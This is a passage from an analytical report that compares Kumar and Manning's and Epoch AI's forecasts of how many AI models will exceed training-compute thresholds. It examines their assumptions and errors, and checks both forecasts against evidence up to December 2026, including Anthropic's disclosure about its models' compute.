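| Total training compute (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10^27 | 9.3 × 10^27 | 2.9 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| Largest run (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 |
| New models above 10^25, formula | 23 | 32 | 39 | 48 |
| New models above 10^25, published | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| New models above 10^26, formula | 8 | 17 | 24 | 33 |
| New models above 10^26, published | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |

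Anyone who disagrees with an assumption can redo the forecast with simple arithmetic. The forecast's implied size for the largest training run of 2025 was also about right. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released that year, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### The published counts

Kumar and Manning report the stock of models above each threshold at the end of the year. Each cell gives the median, with the 90% interval in brackets.

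| Threshold (FLOP) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 [18–27] | 45 [32–64] | 77 [51–119] | 117 [76–201] | 165 [103–306] |
| 10^26 | 0 | 7 [3–11] | 24 [12–38] | 47 [27–81] | 81 [45–148] |
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 2 [0–5] | 10 [1–20] | 27 [9–56] |
| 10^28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 [0–8] |

They also tried a threshold of 10^29 FLOP and found no models above it by 2028.

Kumar and Manning describe the growth as superlinear but subexponential. It is superlinear because each year adds more models than the year before. The median number of new models above 10^25 rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, and at the upper end of the 90% interval, the stock grows by 37, 55, 82 and 105 models over the same four years. The growth is subexponential because the percentage increase falls each year. The median stock above 10^25 grows by a factor of 1.96 in 2025, then by 1.71, 1.52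 and 1.41 in the next three years.

Compute can quadruple every year without the number of models quadrupling, because most of the extra compute goes into making models bigger. In the formula, the size of the largest run appears inside a logarithm, so each 4.1-fold increase adds the same number of models to the yearly count, 6.3 × ln 4.1, or about nine. If the yearly count rises by nine each year, the cumulative total grows roughly with the square of time. In the published medians, the yearly count above 10^25 rises by 10, then 8, then 8. The lower training share in 2027 accounts for part of the slowdown.

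Raising the threshold would therefore reduce a regulator's workload only temporarily. A tenfold increase removes only about 15 new models a year. At 4.1-fold annual growth, the largest training run grows tenfold in about 20 months, which brings the yearly number of new models above the threshold back to its earlier level. In 2026, the EU would have 32 new models to deal with at its present threshold and 17 at 10^26, but the number at 10^26 would reach 34 in 2028.

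The higher threshold would reduce the stock more sharply at first, from 77 to 24 at the end of 2026, because it excludes most of the older models.

### The missing row at 10^24

The paper has no forecast for 10^24 FLOP, a threshold that several treaty drafts use, but the formula can supply one. Each factor of ten contains about 15 new models a year, so the number of new models a year above 10^24 should be the published number above 10^25 plus 15. The published figures for the higher thresholds support this, since the number above 10^25 exceeds the number above 10^26 by 15, 15, 17 and 14 in the four years.

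| New models above 10^24 (derived, not in the paper) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 47 | 55 | 63 |
| Range when only the largest model share varies | 22–95 | 25–112 | 29–133 |

Applying the formula directly gives almost the same central estimates: 46, 53 and 62. The ranges use the middle 90% of the distribution for the largest model share, which runs from 0.068 to 0.37.

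The cumulative number of models above 10^24 is harder to derive because it depends on 2024, when the simulation treats the largest run differently. The data include 19 such models by the end of 2023, and the formula adds about 53 in 2024 and 37 in 2025. That makes roughly 90 by the middle of 2025, within Scher and colleagues' estimate of 50 to 100. The total would reach about 155 by the end of 2026 and 275 by the end of 2028.

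All of these central estimates are best read as lower bounds, because the historical data cover only notable models. The formula also seems to undercount smaller models, even notable ones. In 2023 it missed about a third of the notable models above 10^23, a threshold 500 times below the largest run. The 10^24 threshold is even further below the largest run implied for 2026, by a factor of about 1,500.

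Kumar and Manning suggest a rough correction, which is to lower k so that smaller models receive more of the compute. For values of k other than 1, the formula becomes

new models above T = (1 ÷ largest model share) × k ÷ (1 − k) × [(largest run ÷ T)^(1 − k) − 1]

For 2026, this gives 84 new models above 10^24 if k is 0.8, and 166 if k is 0.6. The true figure could therefore be several times the central estimate of 47. If a treaty required a licence above 10^24, as an international certification scheme might, planning for only 47 applications a year would be rash. For a ban at 10^24, such as the one in the MIRI draft, the figure is an estimate of how many training runs above the threshold would take place each year if nobody enforced the ban.

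### Testing the method on past years

Kumar and Manning checked their method by running the simulation for 2020 to 2023 and comparing its results with the data ("retrodicting"). For these years, they drew the largest model share uniformly from between 0.05 and 0.5. Each cell gives the observed number of models above the threshold, followed by the simulation's median and 90% interval.

| Threshold (FLOP) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
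|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2; 1 [0–4] | 9; 13 [8–27] | 29; 29 [19–60] | 54; 54 [36–128] |
| 10^24 | 0; 0 [0–0] | 3; 2 [0–3] | 8; 8 [3–10] | 19; 22 [13–44] |
| 10^25 | 0; 0 [0–0] | 0; 0 [0–0] | 0; 0 [0–0] | 4; 4 [0–5] |

All 12 observed values fall within the intervals. Kumar and Manning overstate this result when they treat it as considerable evidence that their forecast intervals will hold too. They chose the ranges for k and the largest model share using data from 2017 to 2023, so they tested the simulation against years they had used to set it up. In four of the 12 cells, both the data and the simulation have zero models, which is easy to get right when no run was large enough to reach the threshold. The remaining cells are not independent, because the counts accumulate from year to year. Some of the intervals are also so wide that a miss would have been surprising. For 10^23 in 2023,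 any count from 36 to 128 would have fallen within the interval.

The retrodiction shows that the method can turn a year's total compute into a sensible number of models. It provides much less evidence about whether the total will keep growing 4.1-fold a year.

The result for 2024 looks like a better test, since Kumar and Manning did not use that year's data to fit the size distribution. Their median for the stock above 10^25 FLOP was 23 models, and Epoch AI had found 24. But they had fixed the largest run of 2024 at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4o. Using their central share of 0.158 instead gives a largest run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a stock of only 18.

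### Sensitivity to the largest model share

It is surprising that a smaller largest run should produce more models. The total compute is fixed, however, and a huge run leaves less of it for everyone else. Under the paper's assumptions the other large runs are also bigger, since their sizes scale with the largest, so the same budget pays for fewer of them. The formula gives these results for 2026, when total training compute is 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP:

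| Largest model share | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.7 × 10^26 | 77 | 31 |
| 0.10 | 9.3 × 10^26 | 45 | 22 |
| 0.158 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 32 | 17 |
| 0.30 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 12 | 8 |

Changing this share within Kumar and Manning's range can therefore change the yearly count above 10^25 by a factor of six. The share also accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty they report. If it varies over its middle 90% but stays the same from year to year, and every other input keeps its central value, the formula gives a stock of 93 to 301 models above 10^25 at the end of 2028, compared with the published interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26, the formula gives 44 to 142, compared with the published 45 to 148.

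There is little evidence for this input. Kumar and Manning had one value per year from 2017 to 2023, discarded one as an outlier, and extended the range below the lowest value in that period because low shares affect the results so much. They favoured low shares based on a judgement about competition, which could prove wrong if the cost of the largest runs drives companies out. When they drew the share evenly from the same range, their median forecast for the end of 2028 fell from 165 to 137 models above 10^25, and from 81 to 68 above 10^26.

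A regulator could narrow the forecast considerably by finding out how much compute the largest training run uses and how much all other runs use combined. Reports under a treaty would supply both figures.

### Sensitivity to growth and the size distribution

The paper repeats the forecast with other assumptions. These are the stocks at the end of 2028:

| Assumption changed | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
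|---|---|---|
| None (main forecast) | 165 [103–306] | 81 [45–148] |
| Largest model share drawn evenly | 137 [88–287] | 68 [39–142] |
| Historical growth of 6.3-fold gets 10% of the weight | 150 [88–268] | 64 [34–123] |
| Historical growth gets 33% | 178 [106–305] | 87 [50–152] |
| Historical growth gets 50% | 195 [115–363] | 101 [58–189] |
| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 [205–637] | 113 [63–196] |

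Growth in total training compute has a modest effect on the number of models above a threshold. Doubling the total in a year, with the largest model's share unchanged, adds only 6.3 × ln 2 models, or about four, above any threshold below the largest run. The effect builds up over several years, but even giving the historical growth rate half the weight raises the median number of models above 10^25 in 2028 by only 18%.

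This is fortunate, because the growth assumption has a problem. Kumar and Manning treat Dean's figure of 3.4 as growth in all the compute used for AI. In Dean's forecast it is the growth of the leading AI company's compute. The world's stock of AI chips grows 2.25-fold a year, the leading company's share of it grows 1.5-fold, and the product is 3.4. Kumar and Manning describe the factor of 1.5 as a rise in the share of the world's chips that AI work uses. (They also swap the two components of the 2.25, attributing 1.65 to chip efficiency and 1.35 to chip production, but this does not affect the product.)

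More recent data also suggest slower growth in total training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute could still grow faster if training took a rising share of the world's chips, though Kumar and Manning assume that its share will fall. If total training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year from 2025, with the same cut in the training share in 2027, the formula would give about 130 models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 and about 50 above 10^26. Both figures are within the published intervals, but the one for 10^26 is close to the bottom of its interval. The count above a threshold near the frontier is more sensitive to growth, since slower growth delays when large numbers of models begin to cross it.

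The size distribution has the opposite pattern. Lowering k to between 0.5 and 0.7 more than doubles the count above 10^25 but raises the count above 10^26 by only 40%. By 2028 the 10^25 threshold is more than three orders of magnitude below the implied largest run, and a lower k allocates much more compute to models that small. The published interval of 103 to 306 for this threshold is too narrow, because it covers uncertainty about growth, concentration and the distribution of notable models, but not the models missing from the database. Kumar and Manning warn about this and advise readers to look at the whole interval instead of the median.

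### Sensitivity to the training share

The assumption that 40% of all AI compute goes to training released models looks hard to defend. Dean estimated the 40% for OpenAI alone and describes that part of the forecast as a best guess. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the way it divides its compute may not be typical of other developers. The 40% may also be too high for OpenAI itself. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Those runs made up an even smaller share of its total compute, which also includes serving users.

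The error may matter little, though. The calculation that reproduces the published counts starts from the compute used to train released models in 2023. Its only other inputs are how fast that amount grows and whether the training share changes, so it gives the same result whether the share is 40% or 5%. A change in the share affects the count only logarithmically. If developers halved the share of compute they spent on final training runs, the yearly count would fall by about four.

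Kumar and Manning also tested much higher training shares, 90% for 2024 and 2025 and 70% from 2026 to 2028, taken from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. These shares are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that a planner divides compute between training and running models in the way that most benefits consumers in the long run. Kumar and Manning suggest that the shares may be so high partly because they include experiments.

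According to the formula, this test should show that raising the share from 40% to 90% in 2024 more than doubles that year's new models above 10^25. The simulation holds the largest run fixed, so all the extra compute goes into more models. The total at the end of 2024 would be about 48, twice the 24 that Epoch AI had found. After 2024, the higher share would add only about four or five models a year.

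### Errors in the published tables

The paper's results for the higher training share are unusable as printed. All 75 numbers in the table for that test are identical to those in the table for another test, in which k lies between 0.7 and 0.9. For example, both tables show 221 models above 10^25 and 105 above 10^26 at the end of 2028. Two unrelated changes to a random simulation would not produce identical tables.

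The numbers probably belong to the training share test. They include a stock of 46 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, close to the 48 that the formula gives for a 90% share. Lowering k should barely change the 2024 figure, which is 19 in the test with k between 0.5 and 0.7, so the 46 is unlikely to come from a test of k. If so, the paper is missing the results for k between 0.7 and 0.9. By the formula, a k of 0.8 would give roughly 240 models above 10^25 at the end of 2028. As of January 2026, the paper's only version was the original from April 2025, so it would be unwise to quote either table unless a later version corrects it.

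A worked example in the paper's appendix has a smaller mistake. The example divides 10^30 FLOP among models to show why a low largest model share produces so many of them. With a share of 0.05, the top band runs from 5 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^28 FLOP, but the paper gives the average size in that band as 1.6 × 10^27, which is below its lower limit. The geometric mean of the two limits is 1.6 × 10^28. Every average size in the example, for shares of both 0.5 and 0.05, is a tenth of what it should be.

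The mistake is only in the printed sizes, because the resulting counts (56 models per band for a share of 0.05 and 5 for a share of 0.5) use the correct averages. The count of 56 is still somewhat high because the geometric mean understates the average compute of a run when sizes are spread evenly on a log scale. The exact formula gives 46. The main forecast doesn't have this problem, since it draws individual models instead of dividing by an average.

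## Projecting from the largest training run: Epoch AI's scenarios

Epoch AI published the other main projection just over a month after Kumar and Manning's. It forecasts the largest training run and then estimates how many models will fall at each size below it, whereas Kumar and Manning forecast the world's total training compute and derive the largest run from that. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the total number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP reaches 235 by the start of 2030. Two other scenarios give 61 and 528.

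### From a hardware budget to a number of models

Three of the projection's six inputs set the size of the largest run:

largest run = investment × hardware price-performance × run length

Investment is the up-front cost of the computing cluster, including chips, servers, switches and cables. Price-performance is the FLOP per second that each dollar of hardware delivers during training.

The projection starts from a cluster worth about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. An H100 chip, with its share of servers and networking, costs between $24,000 and $48,000. At $34,000 each, $3 billion buys about 88,000 of them. If every chip delivers 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, half its peak speed at 16-bit precision, the cluster performs 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. This is close to the estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3.

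From there, price-performance grows about 1.3-fold a year and run length about 1.13-fold. The largest run has historically grown 4.6-fold a year, so investment must have grown about threefold a year to account for the rest. Epoch AI derived the investment trend this way instead of fitting it to records of cluster costs.

The other three inputs determine how many models exceed a threshold: the number of notable models released each year, the number of these that are near-frontier (trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far), and the historical spread of compute across models. To get the spread, Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and recorded how far each model was above or below it. It rescaled the result so that the largest run equals 1, then reshaped the top end to contain the chosen number of near-frontier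 models without changing the total. Finally, it drew models at random from this distribution and counted those above the threshold. In the median scenario for 2030, 11 of the 162 models are near-frontier.

### The three scenarios

Epoch AI varies investment and the two model numbers between scenarios, and keeps the other three inputs the same.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
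| Cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Notable models released, 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| **Stock above 10^26 FLOP by 2030** | **61** | **235** | **528** |
| First models above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors. Developers finish the clusters they are building, but investment levels off, and only one or two companies keep training at the largest scale. One cluster under construction in 2025 was planned to have 400,000 Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI priced at about $17 billion. The number of notable models grows by only three or four a year.

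That slow, steady growth fits the record from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than the 18% annual growth in the median scenario. Epoch AI kept percentage growth for its median because it fits better when the data go back to 2000 and because the number of AI publications has grown exponentially.

In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and earn trillions of dollars. The number of notable models grows 25% a year, as it did from 2010 to 2021. The recorded number has fallen slightly since 2021, but the scenario assumes that the whole fall is due to a reporting lag. A year-old copy of the database provides some support for this, because it shows a similar fall that begins even earlier, as we would expect from a lag.

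The range from 61 to 528 is not a confidence interval, and nobody has assigned it a probability. The two outer scenarios each set all three varying inputs to an extreme, and Epoch AI says the conservative combination of low investment and high concentration isn't necessarily likely. The published 80% intervals apply within each scenario and cover only the three inputs that stay the same across scenarios.

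The median inputs are also not quite consistent with each other. Three billion dollars growing threefold a year from the start of 2025 would pass $200 billion before the end of 2028 and reach about $730 billion at the start of 2030. Reaching only $200 billion by then implies that the dollar figure grows about 2.3-fold a year and the largest run grows about 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

A smaller problem is that Epoch AI's model counts for 2030 are inconsistent. The projection uses only notable models with a compute estimate, of which there were 44 in 2023. Growth of 18% a year gives 140 in 2030, and Epoch AI uses that figure in one place, but its scenario table has 162. Epoch AI also expects only 155 notable models in 2030, including those without an estimate, so the median scenario has more models with an estimate than there should be notable models in total. The excess is too small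 to affect the conclusions.

### The median path

The total number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. That means about 20 new models in 2026, 50 in 2027, and an average of nearly 80 a year in 2028 and 2029. Percentage growth slows throughout, as in Kumar and Manning's forecast. The total triples in 2026 but grows only about 1.7-fold a year in 2028 and 2029.

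At 10^27 FLOP, the first models appear about a year later, and the total passes 100 by 2030. Choosing 10^27 instead of 10^26 would roughly halve the number of models a regulator would have to deal with by then. At 10^28, some scenarios have models before 2029 and others have none, because the year when spending slows matters much more for a threshold that high.

Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold would have to expand its capacity or let the threshold move. A threshold always set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover the models that Epoch's projection counts as near the frontier. Based on its inputs, there would be 11 new ones in 2030 in the median scenario, 3 in the conservative and 56 in the aggressive. The median figure is manageable, but the range across scenarios is proportionally wider than for the cumulative number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

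### Which inputs matter

Epoch AI tested the projection by moving one input at a time from its lowest value to its highest and recording the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP.

At first, the number of models near the largest run has a very large effect on the count, because 10^26 is near the frontier. By 2030 it hardly matters, because the largest run is so far above 10^26 that most models over the threshold are nowhere near the frontier. The total number of notable models then becomes more important. The spread of compute across models matters throughout. Using the distribution from 2010 instead of the one from 2017, which has an unusually different shape, can change the count by up to a factor of two.

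Investment has a smaller effect than the shape of the distribution, and price-performance and run length have very little. Epoch AI says investment matters more than the other two because its uncertainty about investment in 2030 spans a factor of about 300, against 3 to 10 for the others. But its own scenarios run from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33.

This makes some of the projection's weaker assumptions less worrying. For example, Epoch AI later found that the length of frontier language model training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, much faster than the 1.13-fold in the median path. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because developers would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. Runs would reach that limit around 2027. The median path assumes runs of about six months in 2030, so the largest run would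 use around 50% more compute than projected, which is a small error when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

To improve the projection for 10^26, forecasters should therefore spend less time on the price of clusters and more on counting mid-sized models, which Epoch AI's database covers least well.

### Checking the scenarios against the power supply

The scenarios specify only the cost of the largest cluster, but other developers need hardware too. In the median scenario, all the year's training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest run. To estimate total power demand, Epoch AI added up the compute for every projected model, calculated how many of the best available chips would be needed to supply it over a full year, and multiplied that number by the power each chip draws.

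The first versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed too much power in 2030. Epoch AI therefore cut the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario, and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. The revised scenarios give these figures:

| Power needed for training | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 GW | 50 GW |
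| Aggressive | 5 GW | 700 GW |
| *For comparison: all AI data centers* | *11 GW (2024 estimate)* | *about 100 GW (forecast)* |

The aggressive scenario would need seven times the forecast capacity for training alone, and up to $13 trillion of hardware, more than a tenth of the world's yearly economic output. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely. Its later article on construction lead times makes the scenario look harder still, estimating that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. On the earlier trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until around 2035. That estimate applies mainly to all the compute a company owns, which limits how large its training runs can be.

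The median scenario's spending is easier to believe. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also projects that 2030's largest models will require hundreds of billions of dollars. Computing capacity has kept pace so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The median scenario needs the largest cluster's capacity to grow about 3.9-fold a year if investment triples, or 3.0-fold if it follows the slower path to $200 billion.

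Power is a bigger difficulty, even for the median scenario. In a study with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI finds that more than 100 GW of AI capacity is plausible by 2030 and that AI's power use is currently split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. With that split, training would get about 33 GW of 100 GW, well short of the 50 GW that the median scenario needs for training notable models. The shortfall is much larger if final training runs take as small a share as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

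The effect on the counts would be limited, though. If only 10 GW were available for these runs in 2030 and the largest run kept the same share of that power, that run would be a fifth of its projected size, a reduction equal to about one year's growth at the historical rate. The first models above 10^28 FLOP could arrive noticeably later, but the total number above 10^26 FLOP would change much less, since most of those models would be far above that threshold.

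### Staff forecasts and backtests

In March 2025, 13 members of Epoch AI's staff forecast the investment in the largest run of 2028 and the number of models near the largest run in 2027. The scenarios roughly match their average forecasts, which suggests that colleagues find the inputs reasonable but isn't independent evidence that the inputs are right. One input, the aggressive scenario's assumption that 18% of all notable models are near the frontier, was chosen mainly to make the scenario consistent with a staff forecast from July 2024. In that forecast, the average 90th percentile was 25 models above 10^26 by 2026.

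The backtests are more informative. Epoch AI fitted the projection to data up to the end of 2022 and used it to predict how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3 existed, the average error was 8.5 models.

This test is fairer than Kumar and Manning's because the fitted data stop before the year being predicted. A forecast from 2019 stayed within about nine models despite the arrival of large language models, which is encouraging. But an error of five models still matters at these thresholds. Roughly 20 new models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so an error of five there would be a quarter of the count. Both tests also predict the same year, so an unusual 2024 would distort both.

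The backtests also cover only part of the method. In them, Epoch AI extended the past trend in training compute directly instead of projecting compute from investment, price-performance and run length. They therefore do not show whether a $200 billion cluster in 2030 is realistic.

No backtest could cover the influences that the projection leaves out, such as regulation and algorithmic progress. A treaty that imposed heavy duties above 10^26 would give developers a reason to stay just below that threshold, so the counts are best treated as forecasts for a world without such a treaty. Epoch AI omits algorithmic progress because it could raise or lower investment. Better algorithms make the next generation of models more valuable, which encourages spending, but they would also bring any plateau in capabilities sooner. This omission looks more serious now that Anthropic's McCandlish attributes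 much of the recent gain in capabilities to algorithms, as IT之家 reports.

### The two projections side by side

Kumar and Manning report the stock at the end of each year, while Epoch AI reports it at the start. Someone who compared the two figures labelled "2026" would find 24 models in one and 10 in the other, and would conclude that Kumar and Manning expect far more models. In fact they expect fewer at every date the two have in common:

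| Stock above 10^26 FLOP | Kumar and Manning, median and 90% interval | Epoch AI, median scenario | Outer scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 / start of 2026 | 7 [3–11] | 10 | – |
| End of 2026 / start of 2027 | 24 [12–38] | 30 | 10 and 80 |
| End of 2027 / start of 2028 | 47 [27–81] | 80 | – |
| End of 2028 / start of 2029 | 81 [45–148] | – | – |
| End of 2029 / start of 2030 | – | 235 | 61 and 528 |

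The difference is well within the uncertainty for the first two dates. By the start of 2028, the Epoch AI median is 1.7 times as high as Kumar and Manning's estimate and only just inside their interval. Interpolating between 80 and 235 gives roughly 140 to 160 for the start of 2029, which is close to or above the top of their interval for that date.

Faster growth in the largest run explains little of this. Two years of 4.6-fold growth from Grok-3 leads to about 10^28 FLOP in early 2027, against 4.5 × 10^27 in Kumar and Manning's central case for that year. The ratio of total compute to the largest run is also similar, at 5 in one projection and 6.3 in the other. Putting the Epoch AI values into the formula derived from Kumar and Manning's assumptions gives

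5 × ln(10^28 ÷ 10^26) = 23 new models in 2027

which is the same as Kumar and Manning's own figure, and less than half of the 50 in the median scenario.

The two methods differ mainly in how they distribute models below the frontier. Kumar and Manning allocate compute across model sizes, which gives about 15 new models a year in every tenfold band of training compute, whereas Epoch AI allocates the models themselves, with few at the top and many more in the middle. Epoch AI's median path has about eight models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2027. If that run is about 10^28 FLOP, roughly 40 more must fall in the next band down, between 10^26 and 10^27. The count therefore rises steeply once the frontier has moved far enough for the many models in the middle to cross the threshold. The total number of models is also growing by 18% a year, which Kumar and Manning's method doesn't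 include as a separate trend.

Data from 2023 suggest that the 2027 count would be nearer to Kumar and Manning's 23 than to 50. The largest run in 2023 was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a line 100 times lower would have been at 5 × 10^23. Kumar and Manning's data have 11 new models above 10^24 that year and 25 above 10^23, which suggests about 15 above 5 × 10^23, or a third of the 44 notable models with compute estimates. The median scenario implies 85 to 100 such models in 2027, and a third of them would be about 30. However, this is only one year's data, and the difference between 23 and 50 is about as large as the change that Epoch AI found from using a different year's distribution.

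### How much the agreement is worth

Two projections with different methods agree to within about 40% for the end of 2025 and 25% for the end of 2026. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the projections didn't both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Any missing models or errors in the database's compute estimates affect both projections.

Epoch AI's projection and Kumar and Manning's are linked in other ways. Both assume that the compute growth of the past decade will largely continue. Romeo Dean, whose forecast Kumar and Manning drew on, commented on a draft of the Epoch AI report, and Epoch AI knew of Kumar and Manning's results when it published its own.

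The early agreement was also easy to achieve because the largest run had only just passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. Almost any method that started from the right largest run and a handful of leading developers would have given a single-digit or low double-digit count for the end of that year. The methods' counts can differ more once the largest run is well above the threshold, and they do differ more by the start of 2028.

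The comparison supports the arithmetic of both methods, since given the same data and similar growth, their model counts are not very different over the first two years. It can't show whether the data are complete or whether the growth will continue. For a treaty body planning beyond 2027, the disagreement between the methods is more useful than the agreement, because it comes mostly from the number of models trained with between a hundredth and a tenth of the largest run's compute, which can be measured.

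## How the projections compare with what was known by December 2026

Both projections were about a year and a half old by December 2026. They are hard to check because the latest published counts of models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP appear to date from 2025. For 10^24 FLOP, the only estimate is from Scher and colleagues, who put 50 to 100 models above that level in mid-2025. The evidence since then is indirect, and the most important piece is Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026.

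### Scoring the projections

| Stock | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, mid-2025 | 34 | – | 33 identified, 22 more uncertain |
| Above 10^26, mid-2025 | 3 or 4 | 5 | Expected count of 3.4 |
| Above 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 [12–38] | 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) | No count |

The mid-2025 forecasts are midpoints between the published values on either side. They match the evidence almost perfectly, but this means little because neither Kumar and Manning nor Epoch AI had to look more than a few months ahead. Kumar and Manning published in April 2025, when they already counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, and Epoch AI published at the end of May.

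10^23 FLOP is the only threshold with counts from two dates far enough apart to be useful. Epoch AI had identified at least 324 models that were likely above it in May 2025, and by late 2026 its database had 521 that were or might have been above it, an increase of about 130 a year. The formula derived from Kumar and Manning's assumptions gives 50 to 60 notable models a year at this threshold, so the full count grew 2.3 times as fast as the formula predicts for notable models. The ratio of all identified models to notable ones was 2.1 in May 2025, so the projections seem to have done about as well at this threshold as their authors said they would, although some of the roughly 200 additions may be older models that Epoch AI found late.

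Near the frontier, the missing data are compute figures, not models. Epoch AI says it generally adds major models to its database within two weeks of release. But leading developers publish fewer training details than they used to, so a new model can sit in the database with no compute estimate, or with one that could be wrong by a factor of 30. Six base models have at least some public evidence of exceeding 10^26 FLOP:

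| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision estimate by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | About 2 × 10^26 | Estimated chips and training time |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 9 × 10^26 | New York Times, from Epoch AI estimates |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 × 10^26 | A commenter's guess |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unknown | The same commenter thinks it probably exceeds the line |

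Six is well below the 24 and 30 that the projections give for the end of 2026, and below the bottom of both ranges. But the table can't establish that developers trained fewer large models than expected, because outsiders know so little about 2026. None of the six models comes from China, or from Google or Meta, which are among the five developers with the most computing power. A handful of models from Google, Meta or Chinese developers would bring the total within both ranges.

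Evidence of a real shortfall would have to come from developers' own disclosures. So far, only Anthropic has disclosed anything useful about its 2026 models, and its statement points to a lower count.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models take to train. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many took considerably less. IT之家 reports that he acknowledged a competitive downside to publishing this, but thought the issue too important for secrecy. He also argued that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 misses capable models, and said that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June.

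On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released data on the company's pre-training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心, he thinks algorithms have improved so fast that they now account for most of the growth in capabilities. He suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. He thinks compute still matters, since developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

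McCandlish did not name the models, and some readers took him to be saying more than he did. For example, backslashN summarised the news as Anthropic's frontier models mostly using no more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is about most of the year's releases, so the largest could still be above that level. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 were below it, while the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 were above it.

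That guess fits what Anthropic has published about the relative sizes of its models. Four that were post-trained at about the same time are, in order of size, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If only the largest one or two exceed 10^26, "most" is accurate. Nesov also suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more pre-training. If so, Epoch AI's rules would count the whole Fable line as one model, and Anthropic would have added about two models to the 2026 count above 10^26 despite releasing many more.

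The totals include post-training, but McCandlish does not seem to have said how Anthropic counts compute for a model that continues an earlier model's pre-training, or whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data. The compute involved can be large, since developers now rely heavily on synthetic data and distillation, as Epoch AI points out.

An outsider's estimate of training compute can be wrong by a factor of four, as Nesov's revision for the Opus 4 series shows. He first assumed a cluster equivalent to 50,000 H100s using an 8-bit number format, which gave 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now thinks it more likely that the cluster was equivalent to 25,000 H100s and used a 16-bit format, in which the chips run half as fast. That gives about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither original assumption was unreasonable, but together they put the series above the threshold, while the revised estimate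 puts it below.

If the same was true of Anthropic's older models, the mid-2025 count needs correcting too. Removing the four Claude models would reduce the expected number above 10^26 from 3.4 to 2.2. Other developers' models may not need the same correction. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he says he can't see their figures.

### The estimate for GPT-6 Astra

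The best evidence that some developers went far beyond 10^26 in 2026 concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in the October newsletter post *AI*, says that it took nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations to train. The number comes from a New York Times interactive article of 15 October 2026, which relied on estimates by Epoch AI. OpenAI hasn't confirmed it, and McCandlish says that outside estimates of this kind have been too high for Anthropic.

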